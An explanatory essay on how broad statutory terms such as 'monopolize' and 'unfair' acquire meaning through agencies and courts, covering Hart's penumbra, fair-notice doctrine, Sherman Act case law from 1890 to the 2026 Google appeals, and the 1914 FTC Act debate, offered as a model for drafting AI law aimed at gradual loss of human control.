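# Broad statutory terms filled in by agencies and courts, as a way to write AI law

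## What it means to leave a legal term open

Legislatures sometimes forbid conduct in a few general words and let others work out later what the words cover. The Sherman Act of 1890 makes it a crime to "monopolize" trade but does not define the verb. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 bans "unfair" methods of competition and, since a 1938 amendment, unfair or deceptive acts or practices. These are open-textured statutes, whose key terms are so general that nobody can say how they apply to many cases until after enactment. Elaboration is the content that agencies and courts later add to these terms through rules, guidance, settlements and decisions.

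Leaving a term open is attractive in AI law because the conduct being regulated changes faster than legislatures act. But people have to obey the law during the years when its meaning is unsettled, and the US Constitution limits how much of that uncertainty the government may impose.

### Gold, vehicles and airplanes

The phrase "open texture" comes from a 1945 paper by the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) retells his example of gold. Suppose chemists define gold exactly, by its spectrum, and then find a substance that looks like gold and passes every chemical test for gold, but gives off a new kind of radiation. Neither the way people have used the word nor any fact about the substance settles whether it is gold, so people would have to decide.

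Shapiro and Roberts take a less exotic case, the word "mother", from a dictionary of philosophy. The word worked well as long as the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. Once medicine separated the two roles, it became fruitless to ask which woman was the "real" mother, and people coined terms such as "gestational mother". The difficulty arose because people had assumed, without ever needing to say so, that one woman would fill both roles, and not because anyone had defined the word badly.

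In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or airplanes. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard case and lack others. Deduction cannot settle a case in the penumbra, so someone has to choose and take responsibility for the choice.

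Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks Hart almost certainly drew his whole example, including the airplane, from the U.S. Supreme Court's *McBoyle v. United States* (1931). A federal statute punished anyone who knowingly moved a stolen motor vehicle across state lines. It defined "motor vehicle" with a list of examples, such as automobiles, trucks and motorcycles, and a catch-all, "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". McBoyle had sent a stolen airplane to Oklahoma. An airplane propels itself and does not run on rails, so on a literal reading the catch-all covered it.

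The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction anyway. It reasoned that the statute's words bring to mind only vehicles moving on land, and that a court should not stretch them on the guess that Congress would have written more broadly had it thought of aircraft. Congress added aircraft in 1945, according to Now I Know's *How to Sell a Stolen Plane*. So a definition with both a list and a catch-all failed to cover a machine that already existed when Congress wrote it, and Congress took fourteen years after the ruling to amend it.

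Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in a famous exchange, denied that words alone fix even the core of a rule. Suppose a working military truck is to be mounted on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. Fuller thought nobody could say whether a rule against vehicles in the park excludes the truck without asking what the rule is for. Schauer thinks this is a poor example, since a truck on a pedestal has arguably stopped being a vehicle, and prefers another of Fuller's. A station bans sleeping to keep people from living there, and a tired passenger nods off while waiting for a late train. The passenger is asleep on any understanding of the word. On the point about language, Schauer mostly sides with Hart, because nobody could understand a new sentence unless words carried some meaning from one occasion to the next. But Fuller's question about purpose matters more for "unfair" than for "vehicle".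 "Unfair" has no standard example as clear as a car is for "vehicle", so whoever applies it has to rely heavily on the statute's purpose.

Open texture is easily confused with ambiguity and vagueness. An ambiguous word has two or more established meanings, as "bank" does, and the doubt disappears once the reader knows which one the writer meant. A vague word, in Waismann's narrow sense, has a fuzzy boundary that a drafter can sharpen with a number; Shapiro and Roberts suggest calling a man "tall" if he is at least 1.835 meters. (American lawyers use "vague" more loosely, for any law too unclear to enforce fairly.) Setting a number does not remove open texture, because the drafter does not know what kind of doubtful case will arise.

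A law can be both broad and clear, provided the lawmakers already agree on how nearly all the cases should come out. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, Hart pointed out that a ban on killing covers an enormous variety of acts and still gives people little trouble. Hardly anything outweighs the importance of protecting life, and the exceptions, such as self-defense, are few and fairly simple to state. He contrasted the ban with an imaginary law demanding "due respect for human life", which would leave people guessing about what it required.

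Lawmakers often don't settle in advance everything a term covers, and Hart gave two reasons. One is "relative ignorance of fact", since they cannot foresee every combination of circumstances. The other is "relative indeterminacy of aim". In his example, the people who banned vehicles from a park had decided that quiet matters more than drivers' convenience, but not whether it matters more than a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, because the question had not come up. If they write a rigid definition anyway, they settle that question "in the dark" and may have to live with an answer they would have rejected. On this view, leaving a term open can be a sensible choice rather than a lapse in drafting. Hart thought every legal system compromises between rules that people can apply to themselves and questions that officials answer later.

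### Who fills in the term

Hart described two ways to settle the meaning of an open term later. A legislature can require an industry to charge a "fair rate" and leave an agency to specify what counts as fair for that industry. The legislature may withhold all penalties until the agency has done so. Or it can leave the standard to the courts, as the law of negligence does with "reasonable care". People must then weigh the competing considerations themselves, and may learn what the standard required only when a court finds they have violated it.

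American practice has four main channels for filling in an open term, and they differ a good deal in legal force. An agency's strongest tool is the binding rule, which lawyers call a legislative rule. Congress delegates the power to make it. The agency normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments and then issue a final text, which has the force of law. Congress can cancel such a rule by a joint resolution, which takes effect if the President signs it or Congress overrides a veto, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act* (2018) explains.

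Guidance is an agency's published statement of what it thinks the law means or how it plans to use its discretion. It does not carry the force of law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021), and agencies can usually issue it without inviting comments. ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommends that they still give people who disagree a fair chance to argue for a change. Critics complain that guidance binds people in practice without the accountability that comes with a rule. Courts partly address this complaint. *Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms* explains that if guidance does not leave officials free to depart from it, judges treat it as a legislative rule made by the wrong procedure and hold it invalid. The Congressional Research Service acknowledges that guidance can be hard to tell apart from a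 legislative rule, because some courts look at formal legal consequences and others at practical effects.

A consent decree is a settlement that a court or agency order makes binding. The Federal Trade Commission calls its version a consent order. The company accepts restrictions on its future conduct, usually without admitting anything, and usually no judge rules on whether the original conduct broke the law. Other companies can infer from the terms what the government dislikes, but the terms do not bind them.

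The remaining way to fill in a broad term is through litigation. A court applies the term to one set of facts, and later courts follow its reasoning. Once those courts treat the reading as part of the statute's meaning, lawyers call it a judicial gloss.

| Channel | Who makes it | Whom it binds | How easily others can reverse it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binding rule | An agency, with power from Congress | Everyone the rule covers, and the agency | Slowly: the agency must usually go through rulemaking again, unless a court or Congress strikes the rule down |
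| Guidance | An agency | No member of the public | Easily: the agency can usually withdraw or rewrite it without public comment |
| Consent decree | The government and the accused company; a court or agency enters it as an order | The company that agreed to it | With some effort: the court or agency that entered it must agree to change or end it |
| Litigated decision | A court, or an agency acting as a tribunal | The parties; a court's precedent also binds the courts below it | With difficulty: a higher court must reverse it, the same court must overrule it, or Congress must amend the statute |

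When a term is given its meaning matters as much as whether that meaning is binding. People can read a binding rule before they act. A court defines the term while judging someone who has already acted, and the loser bears the consequences even though the clarification mostly benefits others. McBoyle won, but he had to take his case to the Supreme Court to find out what "vehicle" meant.

### Fair notice

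The Constitution limits how open a legal term can be by requiring fair notice. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth applies the same standard to the states. Courts have long held that due process includes being able to know beforehand what conduct the law punishes. The Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025) quotes the test that a criminal law must be definite enough that "ordinary people can understand what conduct is prohibited" and must not encourage arbitrary and discriminatory enforcement. A court can hold a law that fails this test void for vagueness.

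The formula serves two purposes. The familiar one is to warn the public. In *McBoyle*, the Supreme Court asked for "language that the common world will understand", though it was interpreting a statute there, not striking one down. The other purpose, which the Court has called the more important, is to restrain the enforcers. One law that failed defined loitering as remaining "in any one place with no apparent purpose". Nearly everyone does that at some point in the day, so a police officer could use the law to arrest whomever he liked, however widely its text was publicized.

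Courts do not require a statute to be more precise than language allows. They presume that an act of Congress is valid, and they read an unclear statute narrowly if doing so lets them uphold it. They also tolerate more uncertainty when the penalties are civil. They think it fair that a person who deliberately acts close to the legal limit bears the risk of crossing it.

Still, one law on the Congressional Research Service's list of failed laws used more or less the standard that Hart thought a legislature could sensibly set in his example of the fair rate. It made it illegal to charge "any unjust or unreasonable rate" in dealing in necessaries. In Hart's example, the penalties could wait until an agency had said what the phrase meant, but this law attached criminal penalties to the phrase itself. The same words can be acceptable or unconstitutional depending on what has to happen before anyone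 can be punished under them.

### Conduct that is hard to list

Control-eroding AI conduct means actions by an AI system, or by the people who build or use it, that reduce people's collective ability to oversee, correct or reverse the decisions that govern them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument for worrying about it in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and states serve human interests fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need human work and cooperation. If AI replaces that work, the institutions lose much of their reason to serve people, who could gradually and permanently lose influence even if no AI system tries to seize power. For example, a legislator might ask an AI system which bill to introduce, have it write the text, and then ask it what the existing law says. The legislator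 still casts the vote, but if most legislators work this way, elections will go on as before while the substance of the decisions will no longer come from the people elected.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes the mechanisms in this hypothesis and a related scenario. But even a lawmaker who accepts only part of the argument would find it hard to decide which of the legislator's three requests the statute should forbid. Each is lawful now, and each might produce a better bill. Any damage would come from many people doing the same thing over a long time. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats this as a defining feature of gradual loss of control, which it does not trace to one agent causing one decisive event. Kulveit and colleagues add that the drift can continue even while every individual AI system follows its instructions.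 A list of forbidden acts works best when each act is bad on its own, as stealing a car is.

Both of Hart's handicaps, ignorance of fact and indeterminacy of aim, apply here, and the second may be worse. On the facts, Kulveit and colleagues expect some of the harms to be of kinds that people cannot easily "recognize in advance". The aim is unsettled too. To write the prohibition, a drafter would need to distinguish AI that usefully extends human abilities from AI that displaces human influence, and Kulveit and colleagues list how to do this as an open research question.

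A statute could already list some of the conduct. Kulveit and colleagues suggest rules that require human oversight of critical decisions, and a statute could name a few such decisions, perhaps the use of lethal force or the sentencing of defendants. To cover the rest, a drafter would have to use a general term such as "critical", which is as open as "unfair", and trust agencies and courts to give it content. This raises the question of whether the law would be fair to people who must obey it before that content is settled.

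## How courts gave monopolization a meaning, 1890 to 2026

Companies have had to obey the Sherman Act since 1890, but courts took most of a century to settle what "monopolize" means. Section 1 forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Section 2 also reaches a company acting alone. It forbids any person to "monopolize, or attempt to monopolize" any part of interstate or foreign commerce, or to conspire with others to do so. Congress defined none of these terms, yet a company that misjudged their meaning could face criminal penalties and lawsuits from injured parties for three times their losses.

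### A new offense in old words

The Senate Judiciary Committee, chaired by George Edmunds, added Section 2 when it rewrote Senator John Sherman's bill, which had contained nothing like it. The Senate debated the section on April 8, 1890. Senator John Kenna asked whether it would make someone a criminal for succeeding through superior skill. Edmunds replied that it would not, because the law did not regard that as monopoly. George Hoar, another member of the committee, assured the senators that "monopoly" was a technical term of the common law, the judge-made law that the United States inherited from England. He said it meant taking a trade for oneself "by means which prevent other men from engaging in fair competition", and gave the example of buying up everyone else in the business.

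Edmunds also read out two definitions from Webster's dictionary. Under one, a merchant monopolizes sugar or tea by acquiring all of it to control its sale, and the definition does not mention fair or unfair means. The senators had therefore heard, on the same day, Hoar's account of the offense, in which the wrong was how someone got the market, and the dictionary's, in which it was having the whole market. Senator George Gray, unsure what the section covered, proposed to punish only people who conspired with others to monopolize. The Senate rejected his amendment and passed the bill.

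The common law helped courts less than Hoar had promised. Letwin explains in *The First Decade of the Sherman Act* that judges generally agreed to read the statute in the light of the common law but disagreed about what the precedents required. American case law contained contradictory tendencies, and English courts had been growing more lenient toward combinations. These difficulties mostly concerned "restraint of trade", an old legal phrase. "Monopolize", the verb in Section 2, had no such history. Werden points out in *How Chief Justice White Hampered Development of Limiting Principles for Section 2* that there was no common-law offense of monopolizing, and no law dictionary of the period defined the word. In the common law, a "monopoly" was an exclusive right granted by the Crown. "Engrossing", or buying up goods in bulk to raise the price, had been a common-law crime, but England had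 abolished it in 1844.

Early judges admitted that Section 2 puzzled them. In 1892 Judge Howell Jackson, considering whether officers of the whisky trust should stand trial, wrote that it was "not very clear" what Congress meant. The trust had bought or leased 78 distilleries, which made about three-quarters of the spirits sold in the country, and it offered rebates to dealers who would buy only from it. Jackson held that a monopoly required both an exclusive right and a restraint that kept others out. He found no restraint, because dealers could still buy wherever they liked and other distillers could offer equal or larger rebates.

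Letwin doubts that the rebates were so harmless. A dealer who promises to buy from only one distiller needs that distiller to fill every order. A small rival is less likely to manage this, so the same percentage rebate is worth less to the dealer when the rival offers it. Judges are still arguing about this issue in 2026, in cases about search engines.

Under Jackson's approach, companies at least knew what to avoid. They could lawfully hold most of a market as long as they didn't obstruct competitors. In 1893 Judge William Putnam allowed four counts to proceed against executives of the National Cash Register company, whom the government accused of bribing and beating rivals' employees, among other things. But a Louisiana court had already defined "monopolize" as concentrating trade in the hands of a few, which meant that size alone might be the offense. In 1903 an appeals court explained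 why nobody could read the word literally. It observed that every sale is a successful attempt to monopolize a small part of commerce, so a literal ban would end the competition the statute was meant to protect.

### Literal reading and the rule of reason

The Supreme Court first considered how literally to read the statute in a Section 1 case, *United States v. Trans-Missouri Freight Association* (1897). A group of railroads had agreed on common freight rates and argued that the rates were reasonable. The Court held, five to four, that this was no defense. Congress had forbidden "every" contract in restraint of trade, and the majority would not add the word "unreasonable". It also refused to interpret the statute using the congressional debates, reasoning that nobody could tell how all the members who voted had understood the text. Justice Edward White argued in dissent that the common law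 had condemned only unreasonable restraints and that Congress had legislated with that in mind.

White, by then Chief Justice, won the argument fourteen years later. In *Standard Oil Company of New Jersey v. United States* (1911), the Supreme Court held that judges should read the Act "in the light of reason", so that it prohibits only unreasonable or undue restraints. The case concerned a holding company that combined John D. Rockefeller's many oil firms. White extended this rule of reason to Section 2. He treated the merger of so much power over petroleum as presumptive evidence that the company meant to dominate the industry by means other than "normal methods of industrial development". He found the presumption conclusive because the company had a history of driving out competitors.

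White did not explain how to recognize a normal method, so his opinion gave little guidance to companies that resembled Standard Oil less closely. Werden, a Justice Department economist writing in 2019, thinks this omission set the law back. The trial court had squarely held that legitimate competition, however successful, did not violate the Act, and several earlier judges had reached similar conclusions, but White included none of this in his opinion. After 1911, lower courts cited the opinion but reconstructed the principles for themselves. Werden suggests that White lacked time. After hearing seven days of argument in this case and a companion case against American Tobacco, he wrote eighteen other opinions before publishing these two. Werden still thinks White probably reached the right result in both cases.

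Justice John Marshall Harlan agreed with the verdict but objected to the new rule. In *Justice Harlan's Great Dissenting Opinion*, which a newspaper printed a month later, Harlan (1911) accepted that the company had monopolized parts of interstate commerce, but said "a sense of duty" made him dispute the Court's reasoning. He thought both the statute's words and the Court's precedents barred the rule of reason. Congress responded in 1914 with further antitrust laws, including the ban on "unfair methods of competition", but left "monopolize" unchanged.

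Meanwhile, courts increasingly accepted that size alone was lawful. A federal appeals court held in 1915 that a firm does not violate Section 2 if it takes a market by making a better and cheaper product. In 1920 the Supreme Court refused to break up United States Steel, explaining that the Act "does not make mere size an offense" and requires overt acts.

### How large a share, and how a company got it

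A company's market share still mattered, because a firm with little power over a market can hardly monopolize it. The most influential figures come from *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), known as *Alcoa*. Congress arranged for the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, to decide the appeal because too many Supreme Court justices had disqualified themselves. Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90 percent of a market was enough for a monopoly, 60 or 64 percent was doubtful, and 33 percent was certainly too little. He did not derive these thresholds from anything, but lawyers have used them as a rough guide ever since.

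All three figures described Alcoa's position in the same industry. The lowest counted recycled aluminum as competition and left out the metal that Alcoa turned into products in its own plants. Including that metal raised Alcoa's share to about 64 percent, and also excluding recycled aluminum raised it to over 90 percent. Hand excluded recycled aluminum because Alcoa had originally produced it and so had some control over the future supply of scrap. The choice of what to count largely decided whether Alcoa had a monopoly, and a company cannot learn from the words of Section 2 how to make that choice.

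Hand then asked whether Alcoa had "monopolized" the market or merely found itself with a monopoly, perhaps because the market had room for only one efficient plant. He accepted for the sake of argument that the company had behaved honorably since 1912. Its profits had averaged only about ten percent. But its annual output had grown from less than 42 million pounds in 1912 to about 327 million in 1934, while no other American company produced any aluminum ingot. Hand held that the monopoly had not been "thrust upon" Alcoa. It had excluded newcomers by repeatedly adding capacity before they could enter, and he thought no method of exclusion could be more effective.

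Hand also wrote that the successful competitor "must not be turned upon when he wins", a line that courts still quote. It is hard to see how Alcoa could have followed both statements without leaving customers short of metal until a rival built a smelter. The trial judge had found for the company on every point after considering the evidence for almost a year. Of all the cases in this line, *Alcoa* is the clearest example of a company getting no warning, because the court condemned ordinary expansion under a test that the company could not have found in the statute or in *United States Steel*.

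In 1966 the Supreme Court reduced the offense to two elements in *United States v. Grinnell Corp.*, a case about burglar and fire alarms. The first is monopoly power in a relevant market. The second is the "willful acquisition or maintenance of that power", as opposed to growth through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". The Court took this wording almost unchanged from the government's brief. With it, the Court gave an authoritative answer to the worry about skill that Senator Kenna had raised in 1890.

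"Willful" does little to separate good conduct from bad, since every company means to win customers. This did not matter in *Grinnell* because the facts were so one-sided. The defendants held 87 percent of the national market for insurer-accredited alarm services. They had divided territories among themselves, threatened firms considering entry, and bought about thirty alarm companies.

The Court allowed companies to be held liable under the broad verb "monopolize", but it required orders controlling their future conduct to be more specific. The trial judge had ordered the defendants, among other things, to stop "monopolizing". Both the government and the companies objected, and the Court agreed that the order should name the precise practices it prohibited.

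### Narrower tests for particular conduct

*Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* (1985) gave the second element more content. One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and for years had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It then ended the arrangement and refused to sell lift tickets to its smaller rival, even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against it. Drawing on a leading treatise, the Court explained that conduct is exclusionary if it tends to hold rivals back and either is not "competition on the merits" or restricts rivals more than it needs to. Competition on the merits roughly means winning business by offering customers a better deal. The jury had found that the larger company gave up sales its own customers wanted, apparently to hurt the smaller one.

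*Aspen Skiing* raised the possibility that dominant firms had a general duty to help competitors, but the Supreme Court limited the decision's reach in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A telephone customer claimed that Verizon had illegally given rival carriers poor access to its network. The Court placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of Section 2. The ski company had abandoned a voluntary and presumably profitable arrangement, whereas Verizon had shared its network only because a 1996 telecommunications statute required it to, and regulators were already enforcing that duty. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the Court, also warned that forced sharing could discourage investment and would make courts act as planners, setting prices and terms. Since then, a company that refuses to deal with a rival has usually avoided liability, though one that breaks off an existing relationship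 faces more legal risk.

The law on low prices became more definite still in *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), in which one cigarette maker accused another of selling generic cigarettes at a loss to discipline it. The Supreme Court required anyone bringing such a claim to show that the prices were below some appropriate measure of cost and that the company charging them had a realistic prospect of recoupment, meaning that it could later charge enough above the competitive price to recover its losses. Without recoupment, customers simply benefit from the lower prices. The case arose under a price discrimination statute, but the Court applied essentially the same conditions to Section 2. It did not settle which measure of cost to use, but a company can now compare its prices with its costs before it acts, which gives it better warning than *Alcoa* did.

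The *Brooke Group* rule may also permit one of the practices that persuaded Congress to pass the Act. Witnesses told Congress in 1888 that Standard Oil cut prices in one district to ruin competitors while it made full profits elsewhere. The government later argued that some of those prices were below cost. But according to a modern biography of Rockefeller that Werden cites, the company routinely priced at cost where it faced competition, which *Brooke Group* would allow.

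### The *Microsoft* steps

These narrower tests do not cover most of what a dominant firm can do. For other conduct, courts rely heavily on a framework that the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out in *United States v. Microsoft* in 2001. Microsoft had a monopoly in personal computer operating systems. It feared that programmers would start writing software for Netscape's web browser instead of for Windows, which would let customers use any operating system that ran the browser. It used its contracts with computer makers, among other means, to keep rival browsers off new machines.

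Once a plaintiff has proved monopoly power, the court proceeds as follows.

1. The plaintiff must show that the conduct harmed the competitive process and thereby consumers. Harm to one competitor is not enough.
2. If the plaintiff succeeds, the company may offer a "procompetitive justification", for example that its conduct made the product cheaper or better.
3. The plaintiff may then rebut the justification.
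4. If the justification survives, the plaintiff must show that the harm outweighs the benefit.

Throughout, the court looks at the effect of the conduct. Evidence of intent matters only if it helps predict or explain that effect. In *Standard Oil*, the Supreme Court had instead used conduct mainly as evidence of the company's intent.

The steps can distinguish between similar kinds of conduct, as the license terms for Windows show. Microsoft forbade computer makers to remove its browser icon from the desktop or to change what users saw when they first started the machine. The court found that both terms kept rival browsers out for reasons unrelated to the quality of Microsoft's own. Microsoft replied that it held the copyright in Windows and could license it as it pleased. The judges rejected this argument, comparing it to a claim that nobody can be liable for what he does with his own baseball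 bat. But they accepted a related ban on programs that automatically replaced the Windows desktop with another interface, because such a program changed Microsoft's product drastically and the ban did little harm to competition.

The fourth step is the least predictable, because a lost competitor and a more convenient product can't be measured in the same unit. In September 2008 the Justice Department tried to give more guidance in a report on Section 2, *Competition and Monopoly*. For conduct without a specific test, it proposed finding a violation only if the harm was substantially disproportionate to the benefit. It also suggested that exclusive contracts should be lawful if they closed off less than 30 percent of customers or distribution. Three of the four members of the Federal Trade Commission, which shares antitrust enforcement with the Department, immediately objected that the report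 would badly weaken the law.

In May 2009, under a new administration, the Department withdrew the report about eight months after issuing it. A company that had drafted its contracts around the 30 percent figure could no longer take comfort from it. Because the report was only guidance, the figure had never protected the company from the Commission, the states or private plaintiffs.

### A default contract under the *Microsoft* steps

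A court has applied the framework to Google's search contracts, a kind of agreement that did not exist in 1890. Google pays companies such as Apple and Samsung a share of its advertising revenue to make it the default search engine on their browsers and phones. The Justice Department sued in 2020, and Judge Amit Mehta ruled against Google in August 2024.

Mehta first considered whether Google had monopoly power. Google handled about 90 percent of general searches in the United States, a share Hand would have considered enough for a monopoly. On harm to competition, Mehta found that the contracts covered roughly half of all such searches. Users can change a default with a few taps, but most do not. Rivals therefore received fewer searches, so they had less reason to invest and less of the data on searches and clicks that search engines use to improve.

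Google then argued in its defense that the defaults gave people the search engine they preferred, that its payments helped keep phones cheap and browsers good, and that it had won the contracts by competing for them. Mehta did not accept that these benefits justified exclusive arrangements, so the case did not depend on the difficult weighing at the fourth step.

Judge Jackson would probably have decided for Google. Apple was free to choose another search engine, and Microsoft was free to offer more money for Bing, just as other distillers had been free to offer larger rebates. Letwin's objection to Jackson, that a rival with less scale cannot make an equally valuable offer simply by matching the percentage, fits Mehta's reasoning well. In Google's favor, an Apple executive testified that no price would have persuaded the company to switch to Bing, which suggests that quality was a large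 part of why Apple chose Google. On appeal, Google has returned to the language of *Aspen Skiing*. It argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" and that this principle decides the case, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Both sides accept the principle but disagree about whether paying to be the default counts as competition on the merits.

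In his September 2025 remedies decision, Mehta barred Google from making exclusive distribution contracts, including for its Gemini AI app, and ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop paying for default placement. One reason was that AI chatbots had begun to compete with search since the trial, which made him cautious about predicting the market.

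Both sides appealed to the D.C. Circuit, where the case was still pending in early December 2026. The enforcers want the court to uphold the finding of liability but reverse the ruling that lets Google keep sharing revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). State enforcers argue that without a ban on payments, Google can use the proceeds of its past violations to buy future defaults, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for oral argument as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The parties are also arguing before Mehta about what his order requires. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google complains the enforcers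 are demanding measures he never contemplated.

The Federal Trade Commission's case against Meta failed before the court reached the *Microsoft* steps. The Commission argued that Meta had kept a monopoly in "personal social networking" by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the Commission had to prove Meta held monopoly power at the time of the case, and that it had not done so. He counted TikTok and YouTube as competitors, because people now spend most of their time on Facebook and Instagram watching videos from strangers rather than reading posts from friends. As with Alcoa's scrap metal, the result depended heavily on which products belonged in the market, and here the answer had changed during the litigation. The Commission has appealed to the D.C. Circuit, and Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*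 reports that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and others have urged the court not to revive the suit.

A finding of liability does not guarantee a strong remedy either. In a case about advertising technology, another judge found that Google had maintained illegal monopolies, but she declined to break up that business in an order released in September 2026. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) complains that two judges have now found that Google broke the law and let it keep its competitive weapons. He works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases. Federal enforcers have lost all three of their attempts to break up major technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, and trials against Amazon and Apple are still ahead.

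### Did judges interpret the Act or rewrite it?

Many judges and scholars call the Sherman Act a "common-law statute", meaning that Congress gave courts a general instruction and expected them to develop the details case by case, as English judges had done with contracts and negligence. The Supreme Court has often endorsed this idea. In 1933 it said the Act was as general as a constitutional provision, and in 1941 it said that courts had been forced to work out the Act's meaning case by case because of its wording. In *Leegin* (2007), it abandoned a 1911 precedent under which agreements on minimum resale prices were automatically illegal. The majority relied on economic research showing that such agreements sometimes help consumers, and reasoned that the law on restraints of trade should change as understanding improves.

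Defenders of this approach can point out that it let courts use economics developed after the statute passed. Few economists had useful advice for judges in 1890, and some despised the new law, which Frank Taussig of Harvard called "slap-dash legislation". A century later, the Court drew on a large body of work about when a price cut harms consumers to decide *Brooke Group*. If Congress had written the economics of 1890 into the statute, courts might have had to apply it until Congress amended the law. Congress's delay in adding airplanes to the stolen-vehicle law suggests how long that might have taken.

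Textualists, who hold that judges should apply the words Congress enacted as people understood them at the time, answer that courts have no authority to update a statute. Harlan made this argument in 1911 about the word "every". Congress had left the word in place for fourteen years after *Trans-Missouri*, and a Senate committee had rejected a proposal to soften it two years before *Standard Oil*. Even the Second Circuit, which followed the new rule, wrote in *Alcoa* that the Act had originally covered both reasonable and unreasonable restrictive contracts, and that the 1911 decisions "certainly did change this".

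Werden raises a related objection about Section 2. Since "monopolize" was not a common-law term, judges cannot claim that Congress invited them to continue a common-law tradition about it. He thinks they should study what people in 1890 blamed the trusts for, such as extorting special rates from railroads and sabotaging a competitor's refinery. From this he derives a test based on the character of the conduct. Conduct is permitted if it helps a company only by lowering its costs or serving its customers better, and it counts against the company if it helps only by impairing rivals. He finds no support in the text or the history for judging conduct by its final effect on consumers, a criterion the D.C. Circuit included in the first step of its analysis in *Microsoft*.

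The criticism is persuasive about the missing tradition, but less so as a way of avoiding judicial choice. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes noted in 1904 that in ordinary speech every firm monopolizes whatever business it does, so no court could have applied the word without adding some limit. Werden's history supplies a limit for extreme cases, but a default contract falls between them. It may give users a search engine they like and also deprive its rivals of data, and someone still has to decide how much each effect matters.

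The change in the law over time is harder to defend as interpretation. Werden now gives investment in plant and equipment that lowers costs as an example of unquestionably lawful conduct, and a company that expanded to meet demand as Alcoa did would probably win today. Congress has not changed the verb "monopolize" in that time. It may have been content to let courts correct themselves, or it may have been unable to agree on anything better. Narrowing the offense, as in *Trinko*, punishes nobody without warning, but widening it, as in *Alcoa*, makes the company before the court liable for conduct that earlier decisions had given it reason to think was legal.

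## How the ban on unfair practices got its test, 1914 to 1994

Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) partly because people complained that the Sherman Act had become too uncertain. When the Supreme Court adopted the rule of reason in *Standard Oil* in 1911, critics objected that nobody could predict what judges would find unreasonable, and members of Congress introduced corrective bills within days. Yet the main prohibition Congress passed in 1914 was no more definite. It banned "unfair methods of competition" and left the five-member FTC to work out which methods were unfair, subject to court review.

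### Why Congress refused to write a list

The Senate committee that handled the bill considered listing the forbidden practices but decided against it because there were "too many unfair practices to define", and because businesses could invent new ones even if Congress wrote twenty into the law. Justice Harlan Stone later quoted this reasoning in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. R. F. Keppel & Bro., Inc.* (1934). He also quoted the House members who negotiated the final text. They thought writing a list would be "an endless task". They added that the same practice could be harmful in some circumstances and beneficial in others, so even a complete list would have condemned some useful conduct.

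Many senators were unhappy with this reasoning. Werden (2023), in *Unfair Methods of Competition under Section 5*, follows the debate day by day. One senator complained that lawyers had spent almost all of the debate's 28 days arguing over a single clause. James Reed of Missouri said the clause gave the Commission more power than any king had ever had. Frank Brandegee of Connecticut protested that people were "entitled to know what we mean". George Sutherland of Utah argued that, without a general standard to apply, the Commission would be legislating whenever it first declared a practice unfair. William Borah of Idaho pointed out that Congress had objected to judges applying their own economic views under the rule of reason, and was now about to let commissioners do the same.

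Supporters replied that businessmen already knew what unfair competition was, but they defined it differently. Albert Cummins of Iowa said it meant competition intended to destroy competition. Francis Newlands of Nevada, who managed the bill, said it covered practices "against good morals". George Rublee, the lawyer who had drafted the clause, wrote to President Woodrow Wilson that competition was unfair if it shut out rivals efficient enough to survive. Werden thinks Rublee's definition supplies the principle Congress had in mind, because leading supporters argued for it and nobody disagreed, though he admits a consensus was not evident. Newlands's appeal to morals fits this reading poorly, and the Commission returned to moral language fifty years later.

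Reed twice proposed a definition that listed frauds, threats, false representations and similar acts, and ended with a catch-all for anything else that unreasonably hindered another's business. The Senate rejected one version by 32 votes to 30 and the other by 33 to 29. Cummins said Reed's terms were more uncertain than the words they defined. Another supporter objected that the definition would also forbid fair competition, since any successful company hinders its rivals.

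### Cotton ties, a thyroid cure and penny candy

The courts soon made the clause narrower than its sponsors had intended. The Commission had ordered merchants to stop selling steel ties for cotton bales only to customers who also bought bagging from them. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Gratz* (1920), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Commission's complaint did not describe an unfair method. The Court said that judges would have the last word on what the phrase covered, and that it was "clearly inapplicable" to practices never before regarded as dishonest, oppressive or dangerous to competition. Congress had left the term open to reach new practices, but this reading made it hard to condemn anything without an old precedent.

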